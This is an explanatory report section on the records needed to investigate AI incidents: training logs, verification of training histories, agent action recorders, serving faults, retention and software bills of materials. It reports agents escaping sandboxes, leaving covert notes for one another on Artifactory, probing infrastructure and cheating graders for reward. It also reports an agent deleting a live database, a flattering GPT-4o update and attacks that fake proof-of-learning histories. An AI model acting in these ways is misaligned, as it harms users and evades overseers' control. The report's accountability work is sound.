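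Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that records made for developers also often omit who approved a change and why. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was live and who authorised it, but the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

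One proposal is a single log in which both software and staff write entries. In the prototype, a small add-on to the training script writes an entry when fine-tuning starts, after each pass through the data, at every evaluation and checkpoint, and at the end. Another entry records the dataset's version, origin and number of rows. Staff use a separate tool to enter approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control) and attestations, such as a statement that the data's licence allows the use, each with a named owner and a reason. Because all entries share identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a reviewer can extract the whole history of one model in order. An organisation can add rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

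Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so an edit in the middle breaks the chain. The prototype has no signatures and keeps no copy of the latest hash elsewhere, so someone who controls the file could rewrite it and recompute every hash, or delete the last entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger versions. The add-on is also optional, like any tracker. The log's main advance is that it records human decisions alongside the measurements.

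### Training runs with public records

Public logs of real training runs show how much a chart of measurements would leave unexplained. In 2022 Meta released the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in which the engineers on duty recorded problems and their responses each day. Meta's paper on the model reports at least 35 manual restarts in about two months because of hardware failures. When the model's error began to climb out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. A tracker would show the new rate but not the reason for it, which the logbook gives. Like any diary, the logbook is limited as evidence because the engineers chose what to mention and wrote in free text.

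The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data, code, logs and many intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, as well as the final weights. To find out why training had become unstable while developing OLMo 2, its researchers went back to the batches of data where this had happened and found many documents containing long repeated sequences. They could do this only because they knew which data the model had received at each step.

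Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, also records the decisions made during training. Its researchers describe each experiment in a public GitHub issue before they run it, submit the code for public review, and publish the measurements as they arrive. In their retrospective on an 8-billion-weight model, they explain why they changed the data mixture and learning rate partway through training. Once a plan is public, researchers can't easily change it to fit the results without someone noticing. They can still edit their own issues, however, so the record is not append-only.

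### OpenAI's search for the origins of the July behaviour

Commercial developers rarely publish records like these, but OpenAI has described what it found in its own. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past rollouts, looking for earlier signs of what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

It found impossible tasks in training as well as in the July test. On 8 May 2026 a task required an agent to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which could not reach a protein database file, left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. By the next day agents were finding each other's notes. The research model behind most of the July attack was trained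 while this earlier message board on Artifactory and a route to the internet existed.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for breaking rules. One agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden original and comparing the outputs. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the original, copied the code into its answer, and was rewarded. Another had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and was also rewarded.

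The review also found that agents probed infrastructure outside their task more often over one training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating increased over the contributing runs too. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

The individual rollouts are the strongest part of this evidence. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a rollout that shows both the break-in and the reward shows a mechanism that could have produced the tendency. It does not establish how much that mechanism contributed. The rising rates are a correlation, and they could also have risen because the model was becoming more capable, its attempts were getting longer, or later tasks were broken more often. OpenAI writes, with some care, that such rewards "can reinforce"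 out-of-scope behaviour, and that it believes the improvised messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool.

A direct test would be to repeat the training twice from a checkpoint saved before the increase, once with the original tasks and once with the broken tasks removed and the cheating penalised. If probing rose only in the first run, the case that the broken tasks and unpenalised cheating caused the increase would be much stronger. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Anyone running it later would need the checkpoint, the tasks, the graders and the order in which the tasks were given to the model.

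### The sycophancy rollback

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a simpler case, involving a change to the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data among the changes that the company suspected had combined to produce the flattery. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

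The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published it on 2 May, four days after it began the rollback, and called it an "early assessment". Comparing the old model with the new one can show that the update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but not which part of the update did so, because OpenAI introduced all the parts together. To separate the effects of the three named changes completely, OpenAI would have to train eight versions, one for each combination of changes included or left out. A smaller test would leave out one change at a time. OpenAI did not report either test in its account.

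OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery and started restoring the old model on Monday. An investigator who saw complaints fall that week would need the exact times of both changes to tell which had helped.

People's judgements are the most revealing part of the record. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. No evaluation before release measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A tracker that held only scores would have made the release look uncontroversial, whereas the testers' comments and the reasons for overruling them show that the developer had a warning.

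### How much to keep

Storage limits what a developer can keep, and weights take up most of it. A checkpoint of a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes 2 terabytes (TB). That is enough to run the model, but continuing its training exactly also requires the optimiser state, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each update. A common optimiser keeps two such averages per weight, and many systems also keep a more precise copy of the weight. At four bytes each, these three values add 12 bytes per weight and bring the checkpoint to 14 TB.

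The other figures below assume a run of 100,000 updates and are only illustrative.

| What the developer saves | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights and optimiser state after every update | 1.4 million TB |
| Weights and optimiser state after every 1,000 updates | 1,400 TB |
| Ten million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token | 2 TB |
| A 32-byte hash of the weights after every update | 3.2 megabytes |

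Saving every update is infeasible, but a company that trains models of this size can afford to save every thousandth update. At about $20 per terabyte a month, storing the resulting 1,400 TB would cost $28,000 a month. The rollouts, which were the main evidence in OpenAI's review, take no more space than one copy of the weights.

Developers should therefore keep complete copies of the small and irreplaceable items. These include the code, settings, seeds, data order, reward functions, grader versions and instructions, environment definitions, evaluation results and decisions. They should also keep the complete weights of any model they release or use internally, and all the training data unless someone else has agreed to preserve the exact version.

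Developers should keep every rollout in full where privacy and security allow. Sampling saves little money and can lose rare behaviour. If 100 of a million rollouts contain a break-in, a random 1% sample has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. A developer who has to sample should at least keep the score of every rollout and the full text of any that a monitor flagged.

A developer should save checkpoints at regular intervals, and also save one with the optimiser state just before each change to the data, rewards or settings. An investigator can then find the two checkpoints between which a behaviour appeared by testing the middle checkpoint, ruling out half of the range, and repeating with the rest. With 100 checkpoints, this takes about seven tests. The method works only if the behaviour persists once it has appeared.

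A hash is enough for the checkpoints in between and for extra copies of files that the developer keeps elsewhere. It can confirm that a recovered file is the original, but it cannot restore deleted data. It also doesn't help much with recomputed weights, because tiny rounding differences would change the hash completely even if the training had been honest.

### Testing whether a training history is true

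All of these records come from the developer, who might have invented or altered them. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips log occasional snapshots of a model's weights, so that an inspector could later demand a training history that leads to each one. The inspector would need a way to recognise a fake history. Repeating all the training is unrealistic because a government would need as much computing power as all developers combined, as Choi and colleagues point out.

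In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested repeating only parts of the training run. The developer hands over checkpoints and the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, performs the recorded training steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Hardware differences prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any result within a set tolerance. To save effort, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that fake histories contain unusually large ones.

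Attackers can exploit both shortcuts. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2021) presented the first published attack, which worked only if the attacker could choose how far apart the checkpoints were. Fang and colleagues found one that needs less computation and works at any spacing. Someone who has stolen a finished model draws a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights, divides it into tiny steps, and claims to have trained with a learning rate close to zero. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and each step is 0.007 long (the figures are invented). When the verifier repeats a step, the weights hardly move, so the result lands about 0.007 from the claimed checkpoint and passes. The thief has done no training, and the attack succeeded even against a verifier who checked every update.

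A second attack defeats a verifier who checks only the five largest updates in each pass through the data. The thief performs five large, genuine updates per pass and invents the rest, so the verifier sees only genuine work. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of the scheme without a better understanding of how training works.

Dividing the error by the distance the weights moved counters the tiny-step attack. In the example, the claimed step is 0.007 long and the repeated one has almost no length, so their average length is 0.0035. The error is twice that average, which gives a score of 2, the worst possible. Choi and colleagues include this measure in proof-of-training-data, a broader scheme that also defends against other kinds of fake.

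One defence uses the fading memory described above. If a checkpoint comes from training on the claimed data, the model should do unusually well on the most recent part of it. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, checking for this exposed invented checkpoints and histories that combined two different runs. Another defence requires the developer to calculate the random seed from hashes of the whole dataset. Changing even one character of the data then changes the initial weights and the order of training, which makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that leads to the same model. Testing 1% of the data in this way takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training, not counting any repeated training.

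The scheme can miss training data that the developer never declared. The memory test can't reveal it, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Repeating the right segment of training would reveal it, but a small addition confined to a few segments would probably go undetected. That could be enough to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Since then, researchers have made checking less burdensome and more precise. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where one company pays another to fine-tune a model. The method first measures how much the results of honest training vary between different processors. A committee then repeats randomly chosen segments and rejects any whose gradients (the calculated directions in which to move the weights) differ by more than the honest runs did. It caught all the attacks tested, whereas each of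 three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and the memory test, failed in at least one setting. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage nearly 2,000-fold. The method still assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not cover tampering with the optimiser state.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) propose checking training while it runs. A program on the developer's machines writes a signed, append-only entry for every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also immediately repeats a random 1% of updates to check them. In tests on language models with up to 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower. The chance of detection depends heavily on how many updates are false. With the replays alone, 500 false updates would escape detection with a probability of 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%,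 but a single false update would escape 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma state that the practical version also relies on an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or extract the checking program's code, even though the program runs on hardware the developer controls.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for such trust, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a month of training would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware. Special processors that isolate a computation and attest to it are much faster, but the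 outsider must trust the chip's manufacturer.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid that computation by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a set of weights before an auditor chooses test texts, then proves how well those weights perform on them. This stops the developer from swapping or adjusting the model after seeing the test. The proof provides no evidence about how the model was trained, so it would not help anyone find the cause of a behaviour.

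Reinforcement learning is the largest remaining gap, and OpenAI looked there for the cause in both of its investigations. Choi and colleagues exclude it because their seed depends on data that exist before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces data during training. The chain of updates that Liu and Sharma describe could include rollouts as input data, but it would not prove that the model produced those rollouts in the stated environment or that the grader gave the recorded scores.

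## What to record when a model is running

Training records can explain why a model tends to act a certain way. To explain a particular action, an investigator also needs to know what the model had received at that moment, what it requested, what the surrounding software did with the request, and what changed as a result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a recorder for this purpose. It intercepts each action an agent takes and writes a standard entry with eight fields. The deletion of the PocketOS database illustrates what each field would hold.

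| Field | Contents | Entry for the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | The deletion request as the model wrote it |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that examined the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Whether Cursor's protection against destructive commands examined the request |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, what they saw and when | Empty, if Cursor asked nobody |
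| Execution | The exact command or request that went out | The request that reached Railway, and which token it used |
| Effects | The reply, error or change of state | Railway's reply and the state of the volume afterwards |
| Context provenance | Documents and earlier tool results that the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or live environment | The file that held the token, the failed credential, and the label "staging" or "production" |
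| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tools and its add-ons | The version of Cursor |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority | Empty, unless another agent had passed on the task |

This design is most useful for separating what the model asked for from what the scaffold sent. A scaffold can change a call before sending it, for example by filling in a default value. If the model asked to delete a test volume and the outgoing request named the live one, the fault lies in the scaffold. If both named the live volume, investigators should look at the model and at what it had read.

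The effects field holds the outside service's reply, not the agent's interpretation of it. That reply can still be false. Railway's screen, for example, was wrong about the backups. The entry should therefore include a request number that also appears in the service's own log.

The approval field includes the text that the approver saw, because someone who agreed to "clean up unused storage" did not agree to delete a live database. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action, since any program can write a name into a text field. For delegated work, the entry gives the limits of the delegated authority and the hash of the matching entry in the other agent's log. If a planning agent asks a second agent to free up disk space and the second agent deletes the backups, an investigator can use the hash to find the original request. Bengio,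 Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping such linked records consistent.

Every entry also has a timestamp and a counter that goes up with each event. The counter preserves the order of events when clocks are out of sync. Calls that ran at the same time can share a tag, so that nobody assumes the one logged first caused the others.

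The eight fields describe the action better than they describe the model. They do not include the model version, the system prompt or the sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each piece of text. Pan, in *The Agent Flight Recorder*, a practitioner's guide with almost the same name, supplies most of what is missing:

- The exact model version named in the provider's reply. The name in the request is often an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model without notice.
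- The system prompt as the model received it, after the software had filled in any variables. The operator can store each distinct prompt once and put only its hash in the entries.
- The descriptions of all the tools on offer, because a new optional parameter can change what the agent does.
- All the sampling settings, including any seed.
- The whole input, with earlier turns, tool results and the exact passages that a search retrieved, plus a note of anything the software dropped to save space.

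Pan writes that each of these fields has determined the outcome of a postmortem but gives no cases. The incidents at Anthropic and xAI described below support this claim for several of the fields. Retrieved passages need particular care. Bindschaedler and colleagues record hashes of retrieved sources, but if the owner of a web page had since removed planted instructions from it, investigators could not recover them from a hash.

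Separate fields also make entries easier to find. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a prompt injection, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a query on the policy field returned only that entry. They planted the failure and wrote the queries themselves, and did not compare their system with a mature audit tool, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

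An action that bypasses the recorder will be missing from the log, whatever fields the log has, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not promise completeness. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measured this problem in another recorder. That recorder captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to agents. But across ten test scenarios it captured only about 65% of the expected evidence streams, because it did not yet cover some categories of event.

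### The dispute over the model's reasoning

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the record. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the traces. Bengio and colleagues do too, and specify that the traces should show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. They report that Google's approach is more cautious and includes intermediate reasoning only where feasible.

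The strongest reason to keep the traces is that actions often fit several motives, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

A trace is much better evidence for a suspicion about an agent than against one. If an agent writes that a volume holds live data and then deletes it, investigators can reject the explanation that it had no sign the data was live. If it writes out an unusual plan and then follows it step by step, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But an innocent-looking trace proves little, because written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

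Investigators can also test whether a motive the model stated influenced its action. With the provider's help, they could remove the sentence that expresses the motive, restart the model from that point many times, and see whether it takes the action less often. If the rate stays the same, the sentence probably did not cause the action. This test is possible only if the operator has kept the trace.

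Investigators also need the traces to rerun some agents' steps faithfully. These agents feed the reasoning from earlier steps back into the model as input to later ones, so a record without the reasoning lacks part of the model's input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that removed this reasoning from the company's coding agent. From 26 March 2026, in any session that had been idle for over an hour, the software kept deleting older reasoning at every turn. The agent carried on working but became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools.

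Except for the contractual one, the objections to keeping traces are weaker than these reasons. Traces in different formats can still be stored. Private information in traces can be handled the way Bindschaedler and colleagues already handle it in prompts and documents, by encrypting the content and releasing it entry by entry. The contractual objection is sound because an operator cannot log traces that its provider withholds or forbids it to keep. In that case, the operator should store the provider's request number so that investigators can ask the provider for its copy.

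Ezell, Bengio and their colleagues therefore have the stronger argument, as long as the record keeps reasoning separate from events. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also distinguishes between the reasoning an agent reports and what it demonstrably did.

### Faults in the serving system

Sometimes the cause is in neither the model nor its instructions. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model:

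- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected about 0.8% of these requests at first, and 16% at the peak on 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors appeared in code.
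- In late August, new code for choosing the next piece of text exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable choice.

Recording the model version would not have distinguished good answers from bad ones, because the faults were not in the model itself. Anthropic served Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran around it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

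Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. They also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately link the increase to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added another model, Opus 3, to the list of those affected as late as 12 September.

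Some of the evidence useful in an investigation contains nothing private. If the entry for each request lists the server, the type of hardware, the software build and the route, engineers can compare complaints across servers without reading any conversations. If, for example, one group of servers handled 1% of requests but accounted for 10% of complaints, engineers would know to examine that group first.

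An incident at xAI shows why the record should contain the prompt that the model actually received. On 14 May 2025 the company's chatbot, Grok, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m., that had circumvented code review. The company did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

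Readable prompts had already helped once, in February, when users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it (Fortune, 2025). But publishing the prompts did not prevent the next failure. On 7 July an update to upstream code, which was live for 16 hours, brought obsolete instructions back into use, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler.

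xAI found the cause by experimenting with the instructions, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The company identified three passages, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and one that told it to reply like a human. It published the passages but no measurements in the statement, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the full text that reached the model. A copy of the main prompt file might not include instructions that other code had added.

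The closest case from 2026 is the Claude Code investigation that uncovered the deleted reasoning. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the underlying model weights were again unaffected. Besides the bug, Anthropic found two deliberate changes that had made the agent worse. On 4 March it had lowered the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 16 April it had added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

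Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the reported problems at first because two unrelated experiments interfered, one in how a server queued messages and one in how the program displayed reasoning. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and confirming the cause took over a week. The record of a session should therefore include the version of the user's program, the reasoning setting and every active experiment.

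### Why the same input can give different outputs

Rerunning the model with all these fields may not reproduce its answer, even if randomness in choosing each token is removed. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable next token. Running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

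The differences came from batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy it is. For a small batch, the chip may split the sum of four numbers between two processors and compute (a + b) + (c + d). For a larger batch, it may compute ((a + b) + c) + d on one processor. Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly, just as it can in training. When two possible tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new token.

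Thinking Machines showed that repeating exactly the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result. So the explanation engineers often give, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, does not account for a model's different answers to the same request. But a user cannot control or record other people's requests in the batch.

Software can prevent the differences by always adding numbers in the same order. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55. Improving one component reduced that to 42 seconds.

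The slowdown can be greater in large systems. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the throughput of a whole batch falls by 56% if only one of its 11 requests needs a reproducible answer. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured losses of up to 74% with the standard method. In one test, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally and 88.4 milliseconds in deterministic mode. *CoRun*'s own method, which always fills the batch up to the same size, took 32.6 milliseconds, still about two-thirds longer than normal.

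Some deterministic modes are also not fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. With Google's Gemma3-4B, every configuration sometimes gave different token scores for the same input, for example when the server divided a long prompt into different pieces. Such differences can change the text, but don't always. The researchers' own system gave matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it was slower than the normal modes of both programs.

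Zhao and colleagues do not promise the same output on different hardware or software versions, and Qin and colleagues also assume a fixed configuration. To regenerate an output a year later, an investigator would need the old configuration as well as the old model. Operators must therefore store outputs when the model produces them.

Stored outputs also allow one kind of exact replay, in which an investigator feeds the model's recorded responses back into the scaffold, without running the model, to check what the other software did with them. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried this in ten scenarios, and none of them needed a live model. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not yet supply recorded tool results as it did model responses. A recorder should store tool results in full too.

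### How many reruns an investigator needs

To find out why a model produced its responses, an investigator has to run the model again and measure how often it responds the same way. Replaying the recorded responses gives no information about why the model produced them.

Suppose that an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance that a single rerun misses the behaviour is 0.999, and the chance that *n* independent reruns all miss it is 0.999 to the power of *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the investigator needs this number to be no more than 0.05:

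*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

Investigators would need 2,995 reruns, or about 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs in 1 in 1,000 runs. A thousand reruns would give only a 63% chance. For any rare behaviour, the number of reruns needed for a 95% chance is approximately 3 divided by the rate.

This calculation assumes that the investigator knows the true rate, but a single occurrence in 1,000 runs leaves that rate very uncertain. By a standard statistical method, the result is compatible with rates from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the number of reruns needed could be anywhere from about 540 to 118,000. If 3,000 reruns produce no second occurrence, the original transcript may still be accurate.

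Testing a cause takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt halves a rate of 1 in 1,000, an investigator would need roughly 47,000 runs with each prompt. A good record can greatly reduce the number of runs needed by letting the investigator restart the agent just before the harmful action, with the same input and tools it had then. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent rarely reaches that point but deletes the data in one out of five runs that do. Then 14 restarts would give a 95% chance of seeing the deletion again.

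### Full capture, sampling and triggered retention

An operator can keep everything, keep a random sample, or keep everything briefly and save part of it when something goes wrong. Data volume is less of an obstacle than one might expect. InfoQ describes an outside audit of Claude Code that used a user's own logs of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, about 34 calls per session. Suppose a service handles 100,000 such sessions a day. Each session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each tool call adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, requests and results, at four bytes per token.

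| What the operator stores | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A compact entry for every call, at the 512 bytes that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured | 1.7 gigabytes (GB) | 0.16 TB |
| The full text of every session, stored once | 31 GB | 2.8 TB |
| The complete model input, copied again at every step | 585 GB | 53 TB |
| A screenshot of 500 kilobytes at every step | 1,700 GB | 153 TB |

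The second row is 78,000 tokens per session (10,000 + 34 × 2,000), or 312 kilobytes, multiplied by 100,000 sessions. At the price used earlier for checkpoints, $20 per terabyte a month, 90 days of full text would cost about $56 a month and the screenshots about $3,060. Copying the whole input at every step takes almost 19 times as much space as storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces the model received.

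Cost is therefore a poor reason to keep only a sample of an agent's text. As with training rollouts, a small sample can easily miss the one session that matters. Pan insists on recording every call that writes, sends, pays for or deletes something. Sampling works much better for measuring how common a fault is. In a random sample of 10,000 Sonnet 4 requests from the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, about 1,600 would have gone to the wrong servers.

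Privacy and security are good reasons to limit what an operator keeps. Full transcripts contain customers' documents and sometimes working credentials, which makes the log a target for attackers, as Bengio and colleagues note in describing Google's approach. An operator can reduce the risk by recording which access token an agent used but not the token itself, and by keeping transcripts encrypted and separate from the compact log entries.

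Triggered retention, which resembles what Ezell and colleagues recommend, is a reasonable compromise, but the default retention period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic's routing error began on 5 August 2025, and the company fixed the routing logic on 4 September. With a 30-day limit, the earliest affected records would have expired on the day of the fix. The lower reasoning setting in Claude Code lasted 34 days, from 4 March to 7 April 2026.

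For an agent service like the one in the estimate, keeping the full text for 90 days would have covered both cases at little cost. The operator could keep the compact entries, with their server and version data, for longer. Complaints, monitor alerts and destructive actions should trigger an extension of the retention period. The extension should also cover a random set of ordinary sessions from the same days, because investigators need to know how often the suspected cause was present when nothing went wrong. The operator should immediately ask the model's provider and the companies behind the tools to preserve their own records, since those also have limited retention periods.

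## What bills of materials and content credentials can and cannot show

The records of training and use described so far usually stay with the company that made them. A hospital that downloads a model and fine-tunes it has its own logs but not those of the model's developer or whoever collected the developer's data. Engineers have designed several standard formats for passing part of this history along with a file.

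The oldest of these records is the bill of materials, which manufacturers use to list the parts of a product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components with their versions, producers and hashes, and records which components depend on which others. Companies mainly use SBOMs to search for a particular component. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging library, and companies had to find out which of their products contained the library, often several layers down in components from other suppliers. A company with complete SBOMs could identify those products with a single search.

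### A sample entry for a fine-tuned model

The two most common SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which can describe machine-learning models. SPDX 3 covers AI through two optional sets of fields, called profiles. The AI profile describes a model, including its type, settings and limitations, and the dataset profile describes a dataset, including how it was collected and whether it contains personal information. A separate entry links a model to the data it trained on.

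CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a sample entry for an imaginary speech model built on an existing one. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Field | Sample value | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | text-to-speech-model, 2.0 | Shows which model the entry describes |
| Publisher | Example Inc. | Shows whom to ask |
| Ancestor | base-phoneme-model, 0.9.0, with links to its own documents | Leads back to faults the model may have inherited |
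| Dataset | Speech Training Data, in a separate entry | Lets a search find every model that used the data |
| Dataset version and location | "SNAPSHOT", at a public web address | Shows where the data were |
| Performance | Word error rate of 3.2% | Shows what the publisher claimed |
| Technical limitations | Much worse in languages other than English | Shows what the publisher had warned about |

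This entry would be weak evidence after an incident because it has no hash for the model or the data, and "SNAPSHOT" does not identify a fixed version. An experiment tracker that stores only a dataset's address has the same weakness. CycloneDX has a field for each component's hash, and anyone who may later need the entry as evidence should fill it in.

A bill of materials does not have to contain the data it describes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording a dataset's identifier, the changes made to the dataset and a cryptographic link such as a hash. A hospital could then show which patient records it had used, without publishing them.

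### Government guidance

The main general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies in 13 other countries. It replaces a less demanding US list from 2021. An SBOM should now include each component's hash and licence, cover indirect dependencies at every depth, and carry its author's signature. The author should issue a new SBOM with every release. Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld, which helps investigators because someone can still supply withheld information. However, the guidance adds no fields for AI and lets authors omit non-code files, apparently including training data.

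In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 elements for AI SBOMs. Its seven clusters cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful elements for incident investigations are each model's hash and ancestry, and each dataset's hash, origin and processing. The group considered adding the system's degree of autonomy but left it out.

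Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object in *Driving AI Transparency* that an optional list cannot serve as a minimum, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter common list. Until the industry agrees on one, they want customers and governments to require suppliers to track their components internally and answer questions about them.

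They also note that very large or changing datasets are hard to hash, and that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Customers of the most popular commercial models will therefore often find the fields about data origins empty. An investigator with the power to demand documents should ask for the supplier's internal inventory as well as the version customers received.

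### Tying a file to a process and a signer

A correct bill of materials can still be attached to the wrong file. Build provenance addresses this by recording how a particular file was made. The best-known framework is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The service that builds the software writes a statement that gives the output's hash and identifies the source code, other inputs, settings, and the service itself. At SLSA's build level 1, the statement only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building, so developers can't easily forge a statement from inside their own build. For a model, the "build" is a training or fine-tuning job, and the statement ties the deployed weights to the code and data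 used in that job.

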